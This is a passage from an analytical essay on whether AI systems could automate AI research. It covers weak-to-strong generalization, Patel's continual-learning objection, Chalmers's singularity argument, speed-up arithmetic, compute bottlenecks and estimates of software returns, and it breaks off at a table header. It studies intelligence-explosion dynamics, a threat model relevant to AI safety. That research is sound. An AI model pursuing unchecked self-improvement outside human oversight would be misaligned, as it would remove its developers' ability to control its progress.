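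If their account is right, the weak teacher brought out a skill the student already had from pretraining on a vast amount of text, much of it written by people who were good at the tasks. Superhuman skill might be harder to bring out, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because no person has ever demonstrated it in writing. Future models may also be better at imitating people than these students were at imitating small models, and so more likely to reproduce human mistakes. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer model whose pretraining included no labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

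### Later work on weak teachers

Theorists have tried to explain when a student should surpass its teacher. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed small image networks mathematically in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. When data was plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but they observed that too much training afterwards could undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and the student's training objective. Most explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as a larger network or a training run that ends early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained to the end by the same method. Because this student is trained on a limited number of labelled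 examples, it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, and that may itself keep some errors out.

A more practical problem arises when a teacher must label data unlike the data it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher. Their remedy was to use several weak teachers and have the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with the examples on which all the teachers agreed. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which it was. This method beat the best alternative by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, but it works only if at least one teacher gets something right.

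*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network as a checker, to estimate whether a weak model's answer is right from the model's internal state as it finishes the answer. The student was trained only on the labels with the highest estimates. On general-knowledge questions, the teacher, a very small model, was right about half the time, but 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. A student more than twenty times the teacher's size then answered 87.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 87.0% for the same model trained on correct answers. On hard competition maths, a teacher that solved about 4% of the problems raised a larger student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when the student was trained on correct answers.

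PGR also counts what the student already knew as a gain from the teacher. On general knowledge, the student scored 79.4% before it had learned anything from its teacher, which already amounts to a PGR of 0.78. Ordinary training on unfiltered labels raised its score to 86.0%, a PGR of 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student instead, and by that measure unfiltered labels recovered 87% of what true answers would have added. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence of how much the teacher contributed unless the student's starting score is also known. The same caution applies to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences, while the best method tuned by people reached 0.23.

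The changes a weak teacher went through in training may be more useful to a stronger student than the teacher's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts with a small model that has improved through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The method compares the probabilities that this model gives to each piece of text before and after its training. It rewards the stronger student for text that became more likely and penalizes it for text that became less likely. The student learns how its teacher improved without copying the teacher's level of skill. This gave better results than training the student directly by trial and reward for the same number of steps, and took a fraction of the computation. It can fail when the student reaches situations where the teacher's improvement is a poor guide.

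Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter has a similar limit. It needs some questions with known answers to learn from, though they can be easier than the student's and come from a different collection. It worked less well when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A company training a model on contract disputes could build such a filter from decided cases, and it might work for new disputes of a similar kind. It would be much less reliable for a kind of dispute that no court had decided.

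## Must the builder be as general a learner as a human?

The people who built AlphaGo Zero played Go far worse than their program, but they were excellent learners. They saw that a network design from image recognition might work for Go. When an idea failed, they could work out why and still remember the reason a month later. An AI system that does research might lack this ability to learn as well as skill in the target domain, in which case the history of Go programs would be poor evidence of what it could build.

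### Patel's objection

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that AI companies buy reinforcement learning environments to teach their models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if AI models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't close. He takes AGI to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.

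One of Patel's examples comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and each day brings other small tasks, so building a training pipeline for every one wouldn't be worth it. A person learns them from a little explanation and experience.

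Optimists reply that companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, and then a million copies of it can work out how to learn the way people do. Patel objects that running more copies doesn't make up for what each one lacks. People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn will discover it.

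He adds that the companies don't act as if they believe in this route, since a model doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint to replace a top AI researcher. This is weak evidence, because a company that believed in the route would still want to sell products to consultants in the meantime.

Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, and he thinks it may take another 5 to 10 years to reach human-level continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. But he doubts that a research system without this ability will come first and then discover how to build it.

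Someone on an online forum made a shorter version of the objection, calling the idea a skyhook, an imaginary hook that hangs unsupported from the sky. On this view, a research system that isn't AGI would be pulling itself up by its own bootstraps if it invented AGI. But this version of the objection would also imply that nobody can build a Go program that plays better than they do, and people have built such programs.

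Patel's version is harder to dismiss, because research depends on learning in a way that it doesn't depend on Go. With the missing step filled in, his argument goes like this:

1. Learning as efficiently as a person is a research problem that people have failed to solve in most of a century.
2. Solving it means learning a lot from a limited number of expensive experiments.
3. A system that learns much less efficiently than a child will be bad at this.
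4. So no number of copies of such a system will solve the problem.

The argument is weakest where it goes from "bad at this" to "will not solve it". A reader's reply below Patel's essay argues that the agents don't need to find the answer in one leap, because they only have to speed up ordinary AI research. Suppose AI systems can do nearly all the coding, analyze results fairly well and suggest further experiments. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, it might then take 1 to 3 years. Whether or not the speed-up was that large, people could still supply some of the ideas while it lasted.

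The same reader suggests that the learner could be an organization of agents. Each agent might learn slowly, but together they could notice a missing skill, build practice environments for it and retrain the model they all share. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. Patel himself expects agents to pool what they learn once companies deploy them widely.

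### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The idea that a maker can't give its creation abilities it lacks is much older than these systems. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Applied to all computers, her claim would rule out AlphaGo Zero, since nobody at DeepMind knew how to order a computer to play Go that well.

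Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace's objection. He agreed with the mathematician Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machines of her day and did not show that a machine could never think for itself. He also answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the variant wrongly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians are prone to do, that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, but a person can know the rules without knowing those moves.

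Turing's more important reply was about learning. He estimated that a program able to play the imitation game would take about 60 programmers 50 years to write by hand. He proposed instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to claim that the machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

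This is a good answer to Lovelace, but it doesn't answer Patel. Turing's teacher doesn't need to know what the pupil will learn, but is still an intelligent person. The experimenter tries one child machine after another, judges which learns best, finds the cause of a weakness and thinks of a change that might fix it. Patel doubts that an AI researcher will have these abilities.

Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, comes closer to Patel's worry. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Turing suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea they receive produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few people's minds, one idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, but warned that the comparison was not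 a convincing argument.

Patel's joke about volume assumes that if a million agents would each run out of ideas alone, they would also run out together. They might not if they can build on one another's results, much as an atomic pile can sustain a chain reaction once it is large enough. But if they all make the same mistakes and overlook the same possibilities, Patel is probably right.

### Evolution as a builder

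The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses evolution to argue that people can build human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight of its own, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. The argument needs a small change to apply to an AI builder:

1. Evolution produced people, who are general learners.
2. Evolution has no intelligence and cannot learn in the way a person does.
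3. So a builder doesn't have to be a general learner to produce one.

Both premises are hard to deny, and the conclusion follows. It rules out the skyhook version of the objection, which says that it can't be done, but leaves open how long the process takes and how often it works. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that people could never duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. We can't infer from our own existence how much luck it took, because nobody would be around to ask on a planet where evolution had failed to produce intelligence.

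How long a builder takes to find an advance depends on how good its guesses are and how much compute it needs to test them. Suppose one random change in a million to a training method is a real advance. If one chip can test a change in an hour, 10,000 chips can get through a million tests in about four days. If only a large training run can show whether a change works, and each run takes a million chip-hours, the same search would take more than 11,000 years. A builder whose guesses were right one time in ten would need about ten of those runs, which would take about six weeks.

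A builder without much judgement can make up for it by running many tests when each one takes few resources. When tests take a lot of resources, it needs to guess well. Turing made a similar point about his child machines. He said an experimenter should be able to beat natural selection by using intelligence and by not being limited to random mutations. An AI researcher could be much worse than a person at choosing what to try and still be far better than evolution.

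### Chalmers on makers of better makers

Chalmers's main argument is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person, then extend it into AI more intelligent than anyone. He argues that this AI will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Going from human-level AI to something better depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't clearly extendible, since doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron might not be either, because past a certain point a better simulation is only a more accurate copy. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because people will be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after it produces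 human-level AI.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) disputes this. It argues that progress in learning algorithms had been slow and difficult, and that there is no particular reason to expect a system that learns to understand text or prove identities to be able to improve the algorithm it learned with. Deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, had improved speech recognition, but better speech recognizers had not improved deep learning. Part of this is out of date, since AI agents now write training code, and those in Wen and colleagues' experiment searched for better ways to train a model on a weak teacher's labels. But being good at a task still doesn't make a system good at improving learning algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, for example, excelled at Go but could not improve the algorithm that trained it.

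The last of the three steps relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%.

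Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that such growth assumptions lack sufficient support. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, and that nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. It also cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

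This is good evidence that more hardware doesn't bring proportionate gains in ability. It is less clear what it implies about better designers, and Chalmers's thesis is about how design ability grows with intelligence. The choice of scale also matters. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a steady gain in rating means that the odds of winning against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad questions whether improvement keeps compounding, while Patel questions who can start it, so Thorstad's doubts apply just as much to a builder that learns exactly as people do.

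Chalmers also has a version of the argument that doesn't mention general intelligence, and it fits the question of the builder better. It needs only some ability that grows along with the power to create systems that have more of it. He suggests programming. Suppose human programmers score 100 and can build a system that scores 110. If the power to build grows in proportion to the score, that system can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133. A system that scored 60 but could build nothing above 55 on its own would produce worse and worse successors. At the start, the builder only has to be able to make something better than itself, whatever its other abilities.

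Chalmers points out that a builder's other skills don't have to grow along with its programming, as long as its power to create systems with those skills grows. In his example, better designers may be better at creating happy systems without necessarily being happier themselves. Similarly, a builder could become better at making legal AI systems without learning much law. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly such abilities go together, but suspects that enough of them will.

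In principle, he says, the process could begin with a system far below human level, if it could design something better than itself. But he says people are the clearest example of such a builder, and it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent would qualify. The closest he comes to an example of a less intelligent builder is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change helps. Nobody had built one when he was writing, and he saw large practical obstacles. Researchers usually can't prove in advance that a change to a neural network will help, so they try it and see.

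*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also looks for the specific ability that makes self-improvement compound, and proposes self-reference, which roughly means that a system can work on itself. Turing had already expected that machines would help to write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure. If self-reference is what matters, a builder could have it without being a general learner, since how systems of its own kind work is a fairly narrow subject. But self-reference alone isn't enough for a builder to know which changes to try.

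### Copies and cognitive flexibility

Sceptics like Thorstad mainly dispute that improvement will keep compounding. Someone can share their doubt and still expect rapid progress for a while once AI systems contribute to research. A short burst could matter nearly as much for safety as a long one. The case for a burst often depends on running many copies of an AI system. When a company hires more engineers from a limited pool of talent, the later ones tend to be less able, but each copy of its best AI system for research is as good as the original.

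However, copies share the original's knowledge and blind spots, so a laboratory full of them might overlook the same things. The usual answer is that the copies could retrain, come up with new ideas and specialize in different problems, as human researchers can. Copies of a person could do this, but a system that learned little from its own experience would stay much the same, however many projects it worked on. The argument from copies therefore assumes a good deal of the flexibility that Patel thinks is missing.

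### A specialist in training models

Another proposal is to do without generality altogether and build an AI system that is only good at making AI systems:

1. AlphaGo Zero is better at Go than any person and has no general ability.
2. Training AI models is also a task.
3. So a system with no general ability could be better than any person at training AI models, including general ones.

DeepMind built a specialist in Go first, rather than one in training AI models, because training models involves many different tasks, and many of them have no score. A specialist in training models could get as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero had practice games if each attempt trained a tiny model for an hour on one chip. With 10,000 chips, that would take about 20 days. The specialist might then be superhuman at training tiny models, but finding out whether its methods worked on large ones would take expensive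 runs.

Still, the proposal is useful for some parts of the work, such as the automatic tuning that AlphaGo Zero's builders already used. A builder can also test, at least partly, for the main thing that Patel says is missing. It can give two learning algorithms the same set of unfamiliar games and count how many attempts each needs to reach a certain standard. Even a builder that learns slowly could use this test to recognize a faster learner. The danger is Goodhart's law, since the winning algorithm might be good only at learning games of that kind, and not at learning tasks like reading the biologist's slides.

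### The research steps that depend on learning

If Patel is right, the builder needs a human kind of learning that nearly every child has. A system could have this ability and still be worse than experts at both AI research and the target domain, so his objection doesn't show that a builder must be superhuman at anything.

The word "general" also doesn't fit today's language models well. They know something about far more fields than any human researcher does, but Patel thinks they lack the ability to learn on the job. His strongest examples are tasks like the biologist's, which are too small and varied for each to be worth its own training pipeline. AI research is different, because a company can afford thousands of practice environments for its own most valuable work. If the company retrains a model every few months on the records of its experiments, the model could gain some of what a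 human researcher learns from experience.

This substitute works better in some stages of research than in others. In Build, an agent writes code that resembles code it has seen, and tests soon show whether it works. Much of Run is similar, except when a training run fails in a way that nobody has seen before. Some of Design also involves varying known methods, such as applying a recipe that worked on one model to another. None of this obviously requires a builder that learns like a person.

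A child's ability to learn from a few examples would be most valuable, and hardest to replace with more data, in the Analyze and Decide steps. In Analyze, a researcher sometimes gets a result that contradicts what everyone expected and has to learn the right lesson from that single case. In Decide, a company makes only a few big bets a year and can wait months to find out whether one worked. Records of past decisions may also be misleading about a new kind of learning algorithm.

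A company whose people keep doing these steps can use builders that learn much less efficiently than a child. If the people stopped, the company would find out how much that difference matters. Cotra's guess that the agents of the time would get stuck within weeks fits Patel's view of what they lack, though poor reliability on long tasks could have the same effect.

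## How good at AI research must a system be before it speeds the work up?

A company that keeps its researchers can gain from an agent that fails most of the time. The less time people take to hand over a task and check the result, the more often the agent can fail without becoming a burden.

### One delegated task

Suppose a researcher needs a program that turns old contract disputes into training examples. Writing it would take her four hours. If she gives the job to an agent, she spends 50 minutes describing it and checking the result. To keep the calculation simple, assume that she notices every failure and then writes the whole program herself, without reusing anything from the agent's attempt. If p is the agent's chance of success, then

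expected time = 50 minutes + (1 − p) × 240 minutes

Delegation saves time when the expected total is less than 240 minutes (4 hours), which happens when p, the agent's chance of success, is above 50/240, or about 21%. With an agent that succeeds 13% of the time, the job takes her 4.3 hours on average, so she would do better without it. At a 35% success rate, it takes 3.4 hours. At the 46% that OpenAI estimated for research tasks of two to four hours, it would take 3.0 hours.

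The break-even success rate is the time needed to describe and check a task, divided by the time needed to do it. If good tests cut the describing and checking to 10 minutes, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would help. If the likely mistakes were so subtle that checking took three hours, the researcher would need an agent that succeeded more than 75% of the time. The skill an agent needs therefore depends heavily on how long its work takes to check.

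Good tests also let her run several copies of the model. If each has a 13% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 50% chance of producing at least one working program. If the tests identify that program and she still works for only 50 minutes, her expected time falls from 4.3 hours to 2.8. But copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so the real gain would be smaller.

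She can also choose what to delegate. An agent that succeeds 13% of the time overall might succeed 25% of the time on half of her tasks and 1% of the time on the other half. If she can tell the two halves apart, she can delegate only the first, saving 10 minutes on each task, and do the rest herself.

The assumption most favorable to the agent is that she catches every failure. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time, she misses one in five of its failures, and each missed failure spoils a training run and takes ten hours of her time, her average time rises from 3.4 hours to 4.2, so the agent now slows her down. On the other hand, the calculation treats every failed attempt as worthless, though many contain code she could use.

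In all these cases, the agent is much worse at the task than the researcher, who could write the program every time.

### The work that stays slow

A large speed-up depends on how much of the work AI takes over. Take a project that needs 100 days. If 60% of the work goes ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project needs 40 + 6 = 46 days, so it goes 2.2 times faster. If the AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still need 40 days, so the speed-up can never be more than 2.5, however good the AI is at its share. In general, if a share s of the work goes k times faster,

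speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the work AI takes over | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

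A company in the top row gains little from an AI system that is better at the 60% AI already does. It would gain much more from a system that could also do the next 30%, even if that system were faster than a person at that work but no better.

The formula also explains why a large gain at one task can have a small effect on the whole. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, one of whom expected tools that would make coding five times faster. If coding takes up 30% of a researcher's week, such tools would make the week's work only 1.3 times faster.

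*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI research going 100 times faster within a few years. For that to happen, AI would have to take over at least 99% of the work, including the time spent waiting for experiments. In a reply, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls this very unlikely. He argues that the parts of research with clear scores, such as getting more out of each chip, aren't what limits progress. Researchers also look through data, build up intuitions and start large training runs on a hunch. His example is Tülu 3, where a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made a model better at maths and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

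An agent that ran many small experiments might have found it too, provided it tested maths after training on something else. This is one way the formula is too pessimistic, since it assumes a team does the same mix of work as before. A team that can write code with almost no effort might build ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to build, though it would then need enough chips to test all ten.

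### Experiments and the supply of chips

Suppose a team has 10,000 chips and a typical experiment occupies 100 of them for a day. The team can run at most 100 experiments a day, whether an engineer takes a week to write each one or an agent takes an hour. If its people already keep the chips busy, faster coding adds no experiments.

Better judgement would still help. If a team runs 100 experiments a day and one in 50 leads to an improvement, it finds two improvements a day. A system that chose experiments better, so that one in 25 succeeded, would double that on the same chips. Forethought suggests that plentiful AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

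A shortage of chips is more serious if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this with data from AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from that work, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that software alone could not drive a runaway acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models.

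Suppose a convincing test has to use 1% as much computation as the largest training run. Someone finds an algorithm that makes all training twice as efficient, and the company uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. A 1% test of the new model takes as many chips as a 1% test of the old one did, so the company can't run any more tests than before. If small tests stay informative, it can run twice as many.

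Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, but the benefits of some methods only become clear at large scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when there is plenty of computing power.

### Systems that could replace the researchers

To fully automate AI research, a system must also do the remaining slow work. Forethought calls such a system ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and defines it as able to substitute for any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. Field and colleagues use the same acronym for any system that can contribute meaningfully to developing leading models, which today's coding agents arguably already do.

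The AI Futures Project defines two milestones. An automated coder can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI project. A superhuman AI researcher can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic test. It defines AI research as automatable when AI systems can make improvements on their own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or because they were slow to change.

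| Milestone | Work it covers | Skill it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | All the programming | As good as the project's programmers, while people can still supply the research taste |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | All of AI research | As good as the best human researcher, as well as faster and cheaper |
| ASARA (Forethought) | Everything a remote research worker does | Good enough to replace any employee, including the best |
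| Automatable research (Cunningham and colleagues) | Making improvements to AI | Results as good as people's for the same money, even if each copy is weaker |

None of these milestones requires more than top-human skill at any single task. The word "superhuman" in the second can be misleading, since a system that only matched the best researcher's skill but worked faster would meet the definition. However, a system that could replace every employee would have a wider range of skills than any of them, because nobody is the best engineer, the best statistician and the best judge of ideas at once.

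The economic test is the easiest for a weaker system to pass, because many copies can make up for limited skill. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way (2 million to 200 million). They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that a model uses on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours.

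This assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people.

Copies of an AI system would help most with work that splits into separate pieces. If a training run fails and there are 200 possible causes, 200 copies can each check one. For other work, Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

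Economists use an exponent, λ, to describe how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. Even with λ at 0.5, going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million copies of an equally good AI would speed up progress a hundredfold, if there were enough chips for their experiments.

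### How one doubling leads to the next

Even a hundredfold speed-up could fade as improvements become harder to find. Forethought measures this difficulty with r, the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and code. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI research, for example by running twice as many copies of an AI.

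Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the calculation goes like this:

1. To double the software, the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI workforce is twice as large, so it gets through that work in half the time.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

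If r is 2, this factor is about 0.71, so when the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 21, 15 and 11. If r is 0.5, the factor is 2, and the doublings take one month, two months, four months and then eight. The software still improves eightfold in the first seven months, but it takes another eight months to double again. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so acceleration sustains itself only while r is above 1.

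Software progress can be fast even while it slows down. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

This calculation doesn't require an AI researcher to get better at research. Its skill can stay the same while new software reduces the compute needed to run it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that models of this type describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves smarter. So in theory, a system that only matched human researchers could set off self-sustaining acceleration.

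The steps also leave out how long it takes to put an improvement to use, which Ord calls the generation time. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation took three months, progress could still be very fast. Four generations that multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16 would raise it 1,024-fold in a year. But Ord shows that capability can't become infinite at a fixed date, as it does in the simplest models with r above 1, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

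Forethought expects companies to shorten training runs. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. The company would need more gains of this size to keep shortening the runs.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r for a research workforce made entirely of AI systems, so the estimates compare how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

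These figures leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole was roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made the historical gains while their computing power was growing. The lowered range allows for progress that fizzles out as well as progress that accelerates explosively.

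Chan and colleagues use more recent estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. All three are above 1, but two of the 90% intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, so progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Two of Chan's co-authors, Eth and Davidson, also wrote Forethought's report, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

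The 76% depends on λ as well as r. The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in the standard model, since researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That would still be an extraordinary change, so the uncertainty about λ matters less than whether r is above 1.

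Chan and colleagues list several weaknesses in the data behind r. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, which misses work in neighbouring fields. The estimates of r also use the efficiency of training a model, while the number of copies a company can run depends on the efficiency of running it. Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

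The biggest problem is that computing power was growing throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Suppose that 1% more computing power for experiments adds twice as much to research as 1% more researchers. If computing power stops growing, r falls to a third of its estimated value. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become about 0.4 to 0.6, and every case is a fizzle. The drop would be smaller if AI researchers learned to get much more out of small experiments.

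### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and eight other economists ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if the total effect is greater than 1.

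Suppose 1% better algorithms directly speed up the search for further improvements by 0.2%. They also make AI systems 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search by 1.2%. The total speedup is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8%, which is less than the original 1% improvement, so the growth rate falls over time. If each 1% gain in capability sped up the search by 2% instead, the total would be 1.2%, and growth would accelerate.

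To apply the model to real AI systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains in AI engineers' productivity suggest that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain makes it about four times as productive.

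So the loop doesn't seem strong enough yet, though Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I would put little weight on the exact gap between 9% and 15%, but the comparison shows what to measure. The threshold depends on how much more each improvement in the system helps research, not on how skilled the system already is, so a weaker system could pass it while a very capable one falls short.

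Even if AI systems pass the threshold, new bottlenecks could weaken the loop later. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of research taste as one possible cause.

### What the researchers say is missing

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held with researchers, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, rather than producing them.

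A scientist at a leading AI company described the threshold as whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do until recently. The scientist expected that once models can do this, human time would stop being a major constraint on progress. A PhD student was more doubtful. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and the student argued that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, not what is exceptional.

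Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but their employers also have a commercial interest in optimism. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to interviews, which took place in August and September 2025, so the results can't show what the agents of 2026 lack.

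The PhD student also said that experts with decades of experience struggle to pick the best ideas. If so, matching them may be easier than it sounds. An AI system only has to match them to replace human researchers at this part of the job.

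## Is AI research inside the laboratories going faster, and who supplies the ideas?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measurements of how much AI helps their own research. Each company decides what to count, keeps the raw data and sometimes uses its own models to do the counting, so outsiders can't reproduce the measurements. The companies' interests can also bias the results in either direction. A company that sells coding agents benefits if they look useful, but Anthropic also has a reason to prefer a smaller number, because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

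### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate without help on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate doubled to 46%. The rate varies a lot with the kind of work. The table combines figures that OpenAI published in November with others from the same report, as listed in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

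| Kind of work | Success without help |
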